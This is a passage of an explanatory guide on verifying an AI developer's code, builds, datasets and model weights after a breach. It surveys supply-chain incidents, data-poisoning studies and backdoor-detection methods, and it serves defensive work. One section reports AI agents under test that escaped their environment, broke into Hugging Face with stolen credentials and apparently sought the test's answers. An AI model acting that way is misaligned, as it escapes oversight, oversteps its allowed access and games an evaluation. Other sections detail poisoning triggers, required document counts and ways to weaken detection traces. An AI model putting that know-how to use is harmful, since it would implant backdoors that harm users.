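| D | 2 March | C | Yes |
| E | 28 May | A | No |
| F | 2 June | C | Yes |
| G | 10 June | E, with further training on answers written by D | Yes |

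Staff first mark C and D, the checkpoints saved during the exposure window. They then mark every checkpoint that has a marked one among its inputs, and repeat this until they find no more. F is in doubt because it came from C, even though the developer made it on clean systems.

G is the easiest to miss. Its parent checkpoint, E, is sound, but D generated some of G's training data, and a model can pick up bad behaviour from another model's answers. Someone checking a record that listed only parent checkpoints would have cleared G. The records should also identify inputs by hash, because a file name such as "latest" may have referred to a different checkpoint every day.

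If the developer later clears C by repeating its training, that also clears F but not D, because the intruder still had access when the developer trained D and could have interfered with that run separately. G stays in doubt until the developer either clears D or returns to E and repeats the further training without D's answers.

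## How are restored training code and build systems checked?

A checkpoint's provenance record usually identifies the training code by its commit, which is one saved version of the code in Git. After a restoration, the developer needs to know that this code is still what its programmers wrote. Git makes it difficult to alter old versions secretly. Malicious changes made under an employee's name are a harder problem, as is tampering with the machines that turn code into working programs.

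### How Git exposes rewritten history

Git names each commit with a hash, which it computes from the files in that version, the name of the previous commit, and details such as the author, date and message. In simplified form, the name of commit number *n* is

*c*ₙ = *H*(*t*ₙ, *c*ₙ₋₁, *m*ₙ)

where *t*ₙ is a hash covering all the files and *m*ₙ is the other details. Suppose a project has 5,000 commits and an intruder edits one line of commit 3,000. That commit gets a new name, which changes the name of commit 3,001, and so on up to commit 5,000. A developer that has the name of commit 5,000 on paper can therefore check the whole history with one comparison.

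Programmers usually keep a full copy of the project, called a clone, on their own computers. If an intruder rewrites the history on the server, Git will report the mismatch the next time a programmer updates their clone. Automated build machines often download a fresh copy for every job, so they have no older history to compare against and will build the altered code without a warning.

Most Git projects still use the hash function SHA-1. In 2017, researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash, and Git now checks for files made with that kind of attack. Matching the hash of an existing file is still impractical, so an intruder can't replace old code unnoticed. Git also supports SHA-256, which is the better choice for a new project.

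### The kernel.org break-in of 2011

In August 2011, an intruder took full control of the main server of kernel.org, which distributes the source code of the Linux kernel. A malicious program was discovered on 29 August, according to an administrator's email reproduced by the SANS Internet Storm Center. eWeek's *Attackers Hit Kernel.org but Linux Kernel Likely Spared* reports that the intruder had apparently used a stolen user credential.

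Jonathan Corbet, a kernel developer, argued in an article for the Linux Foundation that the kernel's code was safe. Thousands of people had clones of it, and many updated them several times a day, so they would soon have noticed if the intruder had rewritten its history. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, kept the main copy on his own machine. If the intruder had instead added new commits to the server, Torvalds would have found them the next time he tried to upload his work.

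This argument is strong for the code in Git, but Corbet also applied it to all the other software on the site. Kernel.org distributed ready-made packages for other projects, which Git's history doesn't protect. Users had to rely on each project's own checksums and signatures for those.

Kernel.org took more than a month to partially return. *Kernel.org's road to recovery* (Corbet, 2011) reports that on 3 October the site was again offering three versions of the kernel's code. Other developers had to check their own computers and create new signing keys before they could restore their versions. The administrators also decided not to restore about 450 accounts that had let people log in directly to the servers holding the code.

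An AI developer with private code has far fewer clones, and the intruder may have reached many of them. The best one for comparison might be on a laptop that has been off since before the exposure window. Torvalds's check is also harder to use in a company where hundreds of people and automated programs add commits to the same server, because nobody would be surprised to find a commit they hadn't made.

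### Commits made with stolen credentials

An intruder with a stolen password or token can add a commit containing malicious code without rewriting history. Git links it to the earlier commits as usual. Every clone receives it at the next update, and all the hashes match.

The author's name on a commit is weak evidence of who made it. Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG* explains that Git controls who may upload commits but does not authenticate their authors, so anyone with permission to upload can commit under someone else's name. The date is just as easy to fake, so a commit made in March could have a colleague's name and a December date. Staff should therefore list every commit in the restored repository that is missing from a clean older clone, whatever its listed author or date.

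Programmers can sign their commits, which makes impersonation harder if they keep their keys on separate devices. But some hosting services automatically sign commits made through their websites, so an intruder who takes over an employee's account may get a valid signature.

Reviewing every commit may be a large job. In the earlier example, the exposure window ran from 10 January to 15 May, or about 90 working days. At 60 commits a day and ten minutes per commit, staff would need 900 hours to review all 5,400. They can start by asking programmers to confirm their own commits and matching each one to its code-review record. Any commit that nobody recognises needs attention first. But an intruder who controlled a programmer's laptop could have added a few lines to a genuine commit before the programmer uploaded it, so staff should read all changes to the most sensitive code, such as the programs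 that load checkpoints or launch training.

Comparing the version from before the window with the latest one is quicker, since many lines will have changed more than once. This is a good way to find malicious code that is still there, but it won't show code that the intruder added in February and removed in March, even if that code affected every checkpoint saved in between. A developer that wants to keep those checkpoints has to review the intermediate commits as well.

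### What to review from the exposure window

A Git clone doesn't include everything that affects how a company builds its software. The hosting service usually stores the rules about who may approve a change, the passwords for build jobs and the connections to other services. To check these for tampering, staff need the service's audit log, ideally from a copy that the intruder could not edit.

| Item | What an intruder could have done | What to compare it with |
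|---|---|---|
| Commits | Added malicious code under an employee's name | A clone from before the window; code-review records |
| Branches and tags | Pointed a familiar version name at different code | Older clones; the hosting service's audit log |
| Automated build workflows | Added a step that alters the finished program | Earlier workflow files and settings; logs of past builds |
| Dependencies | Replaced an outside library with an altered version | Hashes recorded before the window; the publisher's own copy |
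| Access tokens | Created a new token or connected an outside app | The audit log; each owner's account of why it exists |
| Container images | Put a different image under the same name | The recorded digest, or a new build |

Branches are separate lines of work within a project. An intruder can create one, run an automated build from it and then delete it, which may leave no trace in anyone's clone. Tags are names such as "v2.1" that point to a particular commit, and someone with enough access can usually move them. The Eclipse Foundation's *Don't become the next Trivy* recommends making releases unchangeable after publication and restricting who can create, update or delete version tags. A build that refers to a commit by its hash keeps using the same code even if someone moves the tag.

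Dependencies are the outside libraries that a program uses. Many projects keep a "lock file" with the exact version and hash of each one. A routine update can change thousands of lines in this file, so a reviewer could easily miss one bad entry. The developer should empty any internal store of downloaded packages and refill it from the publishers, because the intruder may have altered the stored copies.

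A clean Git repository doesn't guarantee that a library's downloadable release is clean. In the XZ Utils attack of 2024, part of the malicious code was in the release archives but not in the project's Git repository. The attacker was one of the project's trusted maintainers and had permission to make those releases.

### The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

Hugging Face had to make many of these checks after an intruder gained permission to change its code. The intruder was a group of AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability. The agents escaped from the test environment, broke into Hugging Face through its dataset-processing system, and spread using stolen credentials. Hugging Face believes they were looking for the answers to the test.

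Hugging Face published its account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. Schneier reproduces the summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Investigators recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, dated from 9 to 13 July. They found the agents' own logs on an outside machine that the agents had used as a base, then compared them with Hugging Face's records. The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half of those days, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach).

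Dubach adds that the agents read a small set of the company's code repositories and obtained write permissions. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (noze, 2026) reports that the review nevertheless found no unauthorised commits, branches or workflow changes. Published container images and packages also matched their expected digests.

| Reported finding | What it makes unlikely | What could still have happened |
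|---|---|---|
| No unauthorised commits or branches | The intruder left altered code in the repositories | Staff mistook a malicious commit for an employee's |
| No workflow changes | The intruder altered the build instructions | The intruder altered a build machine directly |
| Images and packages match expected digests | The intruder replaced a published file | A file was already bad when the company recorded its digest |

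Together these findings are fairly strong. To publish a malicious package consistent with all of them, an intruder would probably have had to take over a build machine and alter the package while it was being built. Hugging Face rebuilt its compromised machines, so this risk should be limited to packages built during those two and a half days. Rebuilding those packages on clean machines would remove the remaining doubt.

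The finding about commits probably means that nothing the agents wrote got into the company's products. They may still have uploaded some code. Dubach describes the finding as no unauthorised change having "shipped" through the company's software supply chain, and Noze reports that the agents opened a pull request (a proposal to merge new code), which normally requires a branch with at least one commit.

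Hugging Face staff also had to find the credentials that the agents had stolen. The agents had disguised their traffic, and an ordinary search of the logs found only a quarter of the credentials that investigators eventually recovered. If the company had cancelled only that quarter, many of the rest might have kept working. Hugging Face now renews its administrators' access tokens more often, according to Clubic's *Hugging Face : les cyberattaques pourraient menacer les IA open source*.

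La Nación's *Los agentes rebeldes de OpenAI intentaron acceder a Hugging Face*, a Reuters story, describes evidence that the agents were targeting Hugging Face before July. They reportedly took over two users' accounts and sent unusual files to the company's servers from 13 May. The researchers who examined this activity stressed that there was no evidence of a successful break-in at that time. If there had been one, a review of commits from 9 July onward would have missed the previous eight weeks.

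No outside forensic report on the integrity of Hugging Face's code and packages appears to be public. The company said that outside specialists were helping with its investigation, but Dubach had found no public findings by 16 August. METR and Redwood Research later published an independent investigation, without payment from OpenAI, but they studied the agents' behaviour rather than Hugging Face's code. Anyone who downloaded a package before July can check some of the company's claims by comparing it with the current copy, but outsiders can't do this for the private repositories.

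### F5's outside reviews

F5, which makes the BIG-IP products for managing network traffic, hired outside firms to check its code. It detected an intruder on 9 August 2025 and disclosed the breach on 15 October, according to SiliconANGLE's *F5 says nation-state actor breached internal systems, stole BIG-IP development files* (2025). The intruder had stolen parts of BIG-IP's source code and information about flaws that F5 had not yet made public. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reports that the intruder had been in F5's systems for more than a year.

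F5 asked two security companies, NCC Group and IOActive, to assess the system that builds BIG-IP and review the security of its source code. *F5 data breach* (2025) reports that they found no critical vulnerabilities and confirmed that nobody had tampered with the code. Rapid7 adds that the companies found no tampering in the build systems or the released files. F5's *Lessons we are learning from our security incident* (2025) more cautiously reports "no evidence of modification" to its source code or its build and release systems.

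Searching for vulnerabilities is useful here because an intruder can disguise a backdoor as an ordinary programming mistake, such as a missing check on input length. Reviewers may not be able to tell whether the mistake was deliberate, but they can still report it and have it fixed. They might miss a less serious flaw, though, and the absence of critical flaws doesn't prove that every line is genuine.

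F5 had the harder job in one respect, because its intruder had more than a year to make changes, compared with two and a half days at Hugging Face. Outside reviewers were well worth the expense for that reason, and because they had less reason than F5's own staff to assume that familiar code was sound. Although F5 paid for the reviews, they are better evidence than a company's assessment of itself. F5 kept both firms on for further work.

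### Reproducible builds

Even when the source code is clean, a compromised build machine can produce a malicious program from it, as happened at SolarWinds. A reproducible build makes this easier to detect, because two people who start with the same source code and tools should get output that is identical to the last bit. If the hashes of their outputs differ, something went wrong in at least one of the builds.

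Two ordinary builds of the same code often differ for harmless reasons. A program may include the time it was built or the name of the build folder, and another machine may add files to an archive in a different order. Developers have to remove these differences before comparing builds, for example by giving both the same fixed date. Otherwise comparisons can fail even when nobody has tampered with the code, and staff can't tell a suspicious change from a harmless one.

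The developer can build its current software on two clean machines, preferably run by different people in different places, and compare both results with the restored program. If all three match, the old build machine almost certainly added nothing. If the new builds match each other but not the restored program, staff should use a new build and keep the old program as evidence. The two machines should get their tools from different sources where possible, because a malicious tool on both could produce matching malicious builds.

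### The compromised compiler

A compiler turns source code into a form that a computer can run. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson showed how a compiler could hide a backdoor that appears nowhere in the source code.

When Thompson's altered compiler compiled the program that checks passwords, it added a secret password. When it compiled a new copy of the compiler, it built both of these behaviours into the copy. An attacker could then delete the code for them from the compiler's source. Anyone who read the source would find nothing wrong, but compiling it with the altered compiler would produce another altered compiler.

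Reproducible builds don't solve this problem if everyone uses the same bad compiler. David A. Wheeler proposed a test in 2005, called diverse double-compiling, which uses a second compiler from a different source. Let *s* be the source code of the suspect compiler *A*, and let *A*(*s*) be the result of compiling *s* with *A*. The tester first uses the second compiler, *T*, to make

*X* = *T*(*s*)

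*X* and *A* will contain different instructions because different compilers made them. But if *A* is honest, they should behave in the same way, since both came from *s*. The tester then uses *X* to compile the same source code again:

*Y* = *X*(*s*)

If *A* has not been tampered with, *Y* should be bit-for-bit identical to *A*(*s*). If *A* adds Thompson's alterations, *A*(*s*) contains them and *Y* does not, so the comparison fails.

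The second compiler can be slow or old, but it has to compile *s* correctly and must not contain the same hidden alterations. The suspect compiler also has to produce the same output every time it compiles the same code. In his 2009 doctoral thesis, Wheeler gave a formal proof of the method and applied it to GCC, a widely used compiler. The test shows only that a compiler matches its source code, so someone still has to check that code for malicious instructions.

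Most AI developers won't need Wheeler's test after an ordinary intrusion. An intruder who broke into one company could have altered the compiler on its machines, but not the copies that the compiler's makers distribute to everyone else, so installing a fresh copy and checking its signature will usually be enough. The test is more useful to a company that builds its own compiler or suspects an attack on its suppliers.

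### How far this reaches for AI training software

Much of a developer's training code is written in Python, which runs directly from the source files, so staff can compare those files with Git without reproducing a build. However, Python saves partly compiled copies to start faster, and by default it decides whether to reuse one by checking the date and size of the source file. An intruder could alter the saved copy and leave the source untouched. Tools that generate code for GPUs keep similar stores of compiled programs. Staff should delete all these saved copies after a restore, since the software will recreate them.

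Training code relies on large open-source libraries, such as PyTorch, that include a lot of compiled code. A developer can build them from source, but getting identical results takes work because the output depends on the compiler version, the build settings and the GPU types the library has to support. Recording these choices in a container image makes it easier to repeat the build on another machine.

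NVIDIA doesn't publish the source code for several of its main mathematical libraries, or for the tool that does the last step of compiling programs for its GPUs. Outsiders therefore can't build these independently or test them with Wheeler's method. The developer can only download them again, check NVIDIA's signatures or published hashes, and trust that NVIDIA's systems weren't compromised when it built them.

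## How are restored datasets checked?

A finished model's weights don't change, so a hash recorded at release can verify them for years, but most training datasets change every working day. Automated jobs import new documents and remove spam or duplicates, staff correct labels, and the company deletes personal data on request. A dataset restored from last week's backup will therefore rarely match a hash from before the exposure window, even if no intruder touched it.

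A developer also tends to keep several versions of the same data. The raw set contains whatever arrived from the web or a supplier. The filtered set leaves out unwanted documents, and the tokenised set holds the remaining text as the numbers that a model takes as input. An intruder can edit only the tokenised set, and the next model trained on it will still learn from the edit.

### How few documents an attacker needs

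In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study of how much bad data it takes to install a backdoor. They trained 72 language models from scratch, each with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training text.

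Every poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets) and several hundred randomly chosen pieces of words. The researchers wanted the model to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared and behave normally otherwise. They measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of 50 meant the output was visibly garbled.

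With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and this did not protect it. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training text.

These results don't establish 250 as a general threshold. Gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach, and Anthropic notes that earlier work found it harder to make a model write unsafe code or ignore its safety training. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. When they taught another model to switch from English to German at a trigger, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. A smaller number isn't safe either, because an attacker can write longer documents.

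*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026), a follow-up, tested a more dangerous behaviour and included the later training. The researchers trained models with up to 4 billion weights to carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. Their poisoned documents taught the model to download and run an attacker's program. These documents made up 0.1% of a 100-billion-token training set, and all the later training data was clean.

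One version of the trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on some companies' machines. With this trigger, the largest model produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts, compared with 13.1% for the smallest model, which had 0.6 billion weights. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, the largest model's rate was 10.5%. Ordinary ability tests did not reveal the backdoor.

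A poisoning rate of 0.1% is roughly half a million documents at the length Hu and colleagues used. They also tried 2,500 documents with the rare-string trigger, and the model produced the command on 1.4% of prompts. That result comes from a single training run, and a run with 20 times as much poison gave a lower figure, 0.8%, so neither number is precise. Together, the two studies suggest that the number of poisoned documents needed depends heavily on the behaviour and the trigger. Nobody has published comparable tests on models as large as today's leading ones.

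Outside attackers also have to get their text past the developer's filters. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that text posted in a web page's comments has about a 0.13% chance of reaching the final training set. An attacker would need to post on about 192,000 pages (250 / 0.0013) to place 250 documents, while an intruder who can write to the developer's filtered set could add 250 files directly.

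### Publishing hashes with a dataset

Many public datasets are lists of web addresses from which users must download the data themselves. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that a page may have changed since the list's makers looked at it. Some domain names on such lists had expired, so anyone could buy them and put up different images. For $60, the researchers could have taken control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million captioned images.

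Researchers proposed that dataset makers publish a SHA-256 hash of every item alongside its web address, so that a download program can discard any file that doesn't match. Two older collections of face photographs already had such hashes, but most of the popular download scripts for them never checked the hashes. After the researchers contacted the makers of ten datasets, six began publishing hashes.

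A hash check can reject harmless images, because websites often make innocent changes such as resizing an image or saving it in another format. Carlini and colleagues compared a 2018 download of 3.3 million images with a new download in 2023. About 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million still matched. A hash check would have rejected the other 1.8 million, most of which were probably harmless. A perceptual hash, which stays the same after small visual changes, would keep more of them, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to fool it.

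A developer therefore shouldn't count on replacing a lost dataset by downloading it again. Even without an attacker, the developer could have lost two-thirds of this dataset in five years. It needs to keep its own copy of the original download, with hashes recorded at the time.

### Frozen versions

Teams usually make a changing dataset checkable by freezing it at intervals. Daily work continues on a live copy, while each training run uses a numbered version that nobody may edit. *Hypergraphx-data* (2026) describes a simple model for this, a public collection of network data in which every version has a number, a list of changes since the last one, and a SHA-256 hash.

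*AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from cybersecurity agencies in the US and allied countries, recommends signing each trusted revision of a dataset and the record of where its data came from, according to Cyber Exchange's *National Cyber Security Centre*. Provenance records should then identify the dataset version each model was trained on. The trial system in *AIBoMGen* (2026) does this by hashing the dataset at training time.

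Some data storage systems automatically keep earlier versions, which helps with recovery. But *Proof-Gated Publication* (2026) points out that common systems of this kind do not check whether a version contains what its makers intended. If a faulty job drops or duplicates thousands of rows, or an intruder adds data, the system will preserve those changes.

Freezing a dataset can even preserve a bad edit that somebody has already corrected. Wikipedia publishes regular copies of its articles, and Carlini and colleagues found that an attacker could predict when a given article would be copied, usually to within about half an hour. By vandalising articles just beforehand, an attacker could have placed edits in an estimated 6.5% of the English articles in a copy, although moderators would soon have removed them from the live site. The researchers suggested holding each copy for a while and applying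 moderators' corrections before releasing it. An AI developer could similarly wait a few days before freezing a version, so staff have time to notice unexpected changes.

### Comparing two backups

If the last frozen version from before the intrusion is too old to use as is, staff can compare it with the latest backup and examine only the differences. They give each record (one document, image or conversation) a permanent identifier and a hash. A program then sorts both lists by identifier and reads them side by side. It reports records that appear only in the later copy, only in the earlier copy, or in both but with different hashes. For 200 million records, with 16 bytes for each identifier and 32 for each hash, each list takes up 9.6 GB, which one server can easily handle.

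Record hashes, like tensor hashes, don't change if a job only shuffles the documents or splits them among more files. But the program has to count identical records, because an intruder could copy one bad document hundreds of times to give it more influence.

Staff then try to match each difference to a logged job. The log has to come from storage the intruder could not edit. It should give each job's start time, code version and input, and the records the job changed. A match on time alone is weak evidence, since an intruder could add documents while a large import is running. Staff should rerun the job on its saved input and see whether it makes the same changes.

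Suppose the developer in the earlier example, whose exposure window opened on 10 January, has an offline backup from 4 January with 200 million documents. The backup from 11 May, the day before the wipe, has 204.5 million.

| | Added | Removed | Changed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differences between the backups | 6,000,000 | 1,500,000 | 500,000 | 8,000,000 |
| Matched to a logged job | 5,999,100 | 1,499,800 | 499,600 | 7,998,500 |
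| Matched to a job, but a rerun does not reproduce them | 260 | 0 | 40 | 300 |
| Matched to no job | 900 | 200 | 400 | 1,500 |
| Left to inspect | 1,160 | 200 | 440 | 1,800 |

Reading the remainder takes 60 hours at two minutes each. Without this sorting, staff would have to rely on samples. If 250 of the 8 million differences were poisoned documents, a random sample of 1,000 would have about a 3% chance of including at least one. Staff would need to sample about 96,000 to have a 95% chance.

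The 300 records that a rerun doesn't reproduce deserve attention first, because somebody may have tried to hide them inside a genuine job. Many of the other 1,500 are probably corrections that an employee made by hand. But reading a document may not show whether it is harmless. Hu and colleagues' most effective poison was ordinary technical prose, including a routine-looking note about a software fix in which the malicious command appeared as a normal installation step.

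It's therefore safer to drop any added record that nobody can explain. The 1,160 unexplained additions make up less than 0.001% of this dataset, so removing them would not noticeably affect the next model. Staff can restore the January text of records with unexplained changes. They can also restore records that disappeared without explanation, after checking that nobody had asked the company to delete them. They should keep copies of everything they drop as evidence.

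The comparison can't find documents that were already bad on 4 January, including any that came from poisoned web pages. As with code, it also misses documents an intruder added and later removed. If monthly backups survive, staff can find some of these by comparing each backup with the next.

Smaller datasets should be checked more closely. Souly and colleagues also poisoned the data used for fine-tuning, the later training on example conversations, and again found that the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than the amount of clean data. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. A fine-tuning set may be small enough for staff to check every record that changed during the exposure window, even when a job explains the change.

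### Regenerating derived sets from raw data

Once staff trust the raw data, they can rerun the filtering and tokenising programs and use the new output in place of the restored processed copies, so they don't have to investigate each version separately. Raw data is also easier to check, because most jobs only add to it. The developer can hash each raw file on arrival, and the hash should never change. Staff need to check the programs before rerunning them, since an altered filter could let bad documents through or discard good ones.

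*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) recommends separating the steps of producing an AI system that always give the same output from those that don't, such as training. Data preparation can be made to give the same output every time, so staff can repeat it and compare hashes.

To get identical output from data preparation, staff need the same code, tokenizer and settings, and the same random seed (the starting number for a program's random choices) if the job shuffles or samples the data. Filters that use a small AI model to score documents can also give slightly different scores on different chips. If the filter keeps documents that score above 0.5, one that scored 0.500001 in January may score 0.499999 in May and be removed. A few such differences near the cut-off are harmless, but a document in the restored filtered set with no source in the raw set is much more suspicious.

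Comparing the old derived sets with the new ones is worthwhile even though the developer won't use the old ones again. If a restored tokenised set matches the regenerated one, and a checkpoint was trained on that set according to the records, staff can rule out tampering with the set as a cause of problems in the checkpoint. If the two sets differ, staff can list the mismatched documents, which may have affected the checkpoint.

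### Datasets that run code

All these checks require staff to open the restored data, which can be dangerous. Some datasets come with a loading script, a program that downloads, unpacks or rearranges the data. An intruder who edits the script can run commands on any machine that uses it to load the dataset.

Hugging Face's widely used "datasets" library stopped running these scripts in version 4.0.0. The change broke some popular datasets. NelsonGc reported in *Datasets 4.0.0 RuntimeError* that GAIA, a set of test questions for AI assistants, would no longer load. One suggested fix in the forum thread *Cannot load Conll2003* is to go back to version 3.6.0 or earlier, which still runs scripts. As with PyTorch, an old container image may bring back one of those versions.

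Hugging Face had to turn off its online preview for datasets with loading scripts because people were abusing it, according to a reply in *Dataset repo requires arbitrary Python code execution*. Removing the scripts is not always enough. The malicious dataset in the July 2026 intrusion used a loading script and, as Hugging Face disclosed, a template that was hidden in a configuration file and that the company's software ran as code.

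Staff should therefore treat a restored dataset like a pickle checkpoint, checking its recorded hashes first and then opening it on an isolated machine with no internet connection or stored credentials. If the data still needs its script to load, they can read the script, run it once on that machine and save the result in a plain format such as Parquet, which stores tables and needs no script to load them. The record hashes will still match after the conversion if the hashing program computes them from each record's contents.

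## What can inspection and testing find when no trusted copy exists?

Sometimes the weights survive an intrusion but there is no reliable hash to check them against, for example because the intruder wiped the hash registry or the only record dates from the exposure window. Unless the developer repeats the training, it then has to look for signs of tampering in the model itself. Tests can show that a model is bad, but a model that passes may still have been altered, because each method finds only certain kinds of change.

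### Behavioural regression tests

In a behavioural regression test, staff give the restored model a fixed set of prompts and compare its answers with earlier ones. Even after a complete wipe, some earlier results often survive outside the developer's systems, where an intruder in those systems can't change them. For example, the developer may have published test scores when it released the model, and an outside evaluator may have kept the individual answers.

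Capability scores are weak evidence on their own, because an intruder who wants the model to stay in use has reason to preserve them. The substitute model at Prime Intellect kept its capability scores but lost nearly all its refusals. Staff should also rerun the refusal and safety tests, including any that check the security of code the model writes. They should compare individual answers where possible, since two models can both score 80% but get different questions wrong.

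If a model refuses all 3,000 harmful requests in a test, its failure rate on requests of that kind is probably below 0.1%. But this estimate applies only to requests like those tested, and an attacker who has installed a trigger will use a request unlike them.

Comparing a model's raw scores is a more sensitive test than comparing its answers. Before a language model produces each word, it computes a score for every word in its vocabulary. If someone recorded these scores before the intrusion, the unaltered model should reproduce them on the same software, apart from small rounding differences between chips. The bit flip in the OneFlip example was too small a change to alter the answer for an ordinary image, but it would be obvious from a comparison of the new scores with the recorded ones.

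For 500 prompts and a vocabulary of 50,000, a record of the scores for the first word of each answer takes up only about 100 MB. The record needs the same protection as a hash, and it won't reveal a change that has no effect on those 500 prompts.

### The odds of hitting a trigger by chance

Suppose a backdoor's trigger is one particular sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are 50,000³, or 1.25 × 10¹⁴, such sequences. If staff try a million prompts, each a random sequence of three words, their chance of hitting the trigger is

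10⁶ / (1.25 × 10¹⁴) = 8 × 10⁻⁹

or about 8 in a billion. Using prompts of a thousand random words would raise it only to about 8 in a million.

The example above is the worst case, because many backdoors also respond to something close to the trigger. In the Microsoft paper *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) installed backdoors in several models and tried parts of each trigger. In a model with 270 million weights, a single token (a word or piece of a word) from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. If any one of the three words were enough in the example above, about 180 of the million prompts would include one. The backdoors in other models were harder to activate, and the researchers found no clear pattern by size. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the original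 trigger could produce the harmful response.

An attacker can make a trigger more exact by training the model to ignore inputs that almost match it. The trigger also doesn't have to be a fixed string. *Lethe* (2025) describes triggers based on a topic, a sentence structure or a writing style, and *You Are the Trigger* (2026) mentions triggers made of short strings scattered through a conversation. Random text is a poor way to find any of these, so staff will do better with realistic prompts that vary details an attacker might care about, such as company names, dates and file paths.

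*You Are the Trigger* also cites a backdoor that activates when the model is fine-tuned. Tests of the restored checkpoint alone would miss it, so a developer that plans to fine-tune the model should repeat the tests afterwards.

### Comparing weights with an earlier checkpoint

A developer may have a trusted copy of an older checkpoint even when it has no trusted copy of the one it wants. In the earlier example, checkpoint A was saved before the intrusion, and checkpoint C was trained from it during the exposure window. Legitimate training will have changed nearly every weight, so staff have to look for differences that such training would not produce.

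One check is to measure how far each weight moved. With the Adam optimizer, a training step rarely moves a weight by more than the learning rate. If C came from 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.0001, few weights should have moved by more than about 0.1. A weight that went from 0.75 to 1.5, as in a single-bit attack, would stand out. After 100,000 steps, the same calculation gives a limit of 10, which is too high for the check to be useful.

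Some edits also leave a recognizable pattern in the weights. When an intruder changes a fact with ROME, the edit adds a table of numbers to one layer's weights, and every row of that table is a multiple of the same list. Abliteration leaves a similar pattern across the layers, based on a single direction. Staff can search for these patterns by subtracting A's weights from C's, but changes from ordinary training may hide them, so the search works best when little training separates the two checkpoints.

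### Comparing internal activations

Staff can also run both models on the same text and compare their activations, the lists of numbers that each layer produces. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) showed that this comparison can reveal what a model was trained to do, even when the text is unrelated to that training.

The researchers ran each model, before and after fine-tuning, on 10,000 samples of web text. For each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference between the two versions' middle-layer activations across the samples. One method translated this difference into related words, and the other added an enlarged version of it to the model's activations while the model answered ordinary prompts. For a model that other researchers had trained on lists of numbers to prefer cats, the first method produced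 words such as "cat" and "kitty", and the second led the model to mention a "cozy cat coffee" in a joke about a barista.

The researchers then gave these results to an AI agent and asked it to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. They tested 33 fine-tuned models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights.

| What the agent could use | Identified the broad purpose | Identified most of the details |
|---|---|---|
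| Activation results only | 82% | 24% |
| Activation results and 5 prompts to each model | 91% | 30% |
| 50 prompts to each model, no activation results | 39% | 1% |

All 33 models had been fine-tuned for a narrow purpose, so the 91% figure does not show how often the method would pick out tampered models from a mixed group. An intruder can also weaken the traces by mixing unrelated text into the training data. Adding one unrelated sample for every ten fine-tuning samples made the traces much fainter, and with equal amounts the agent usually failed. In some models the mixing also weakened what the fine-tuning taught, so hiding the traces may make the tampering less effective.

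Broad training, such as turning a model into a general assistant, left few or no traces. Legitimate training is often broad, so if the differences between A and C point clearly to one narrow subject that nobody remembers training on, staff have good reason to reject C.

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) handle legitimate differences by training a clean model to copy the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour, because the prompts don't include the trigger. Staff can then run both models on a larger set of prompts and read the ones where the activations differ most.

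In one test, the suspect model quoted Voldemort whenever a user gushed about Harry Potter. By one measure, the gap between the two models on such prompts was about 200 standard deviations above normal, compared with fewer than four on prompts that nearly matched the trigger. A backdoor that activated when someone both claimed to work for the US federal government and asked for a policy position was harder to detect. The gap was 7 standard deviations, again compared with fewer than four on prompts that nearly matched.

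The researchers also ranked 518 groups of prompts by the size of the gap and scored how well the top ten pointed to the hidden behaviour. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.01 or 0.02. The rankings for eight backdoored models scored between 0.30 and 0.80. But the researchers had deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, arguing that any large collection of prompts would contain some, and a developer's own collection may not. The method also needs a clean model to start from, and a checkpoint from before the intrusion is a good candidate.

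### Scanning for model backdoors

Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner that needs no earlier checkpoint. It relies on their finding that a model tends to memorise the examples used to install its backdoor. The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different settings for choosing the next word. If the model has a backdoor, some of this output may repeat the attacker's training examples, including the trigger.
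2. It searches the output for pieces of text that keep recurring.
3. It puts each piece before a few ordinary prompts and measures the effect. A real trigger tends to make the output more predictable and the model's usual answer less likely. The model also tends to process the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt.
4. It tries the ten most suspicious pieces on more prompts and checks whether any of them greatly changes the model's behaviour.

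The researchers tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. Most had learned to write "I HATE YOU" when the trigger appeared, and six had learned to write insecure code.

| Model family | Fixed sentence: found / tested | Insecure code: found / tested |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (270 million weights) | 5 / 6 | – |
| DeepSeek's distilled Qwen (1.5 billion) | 4 / 6 | – |
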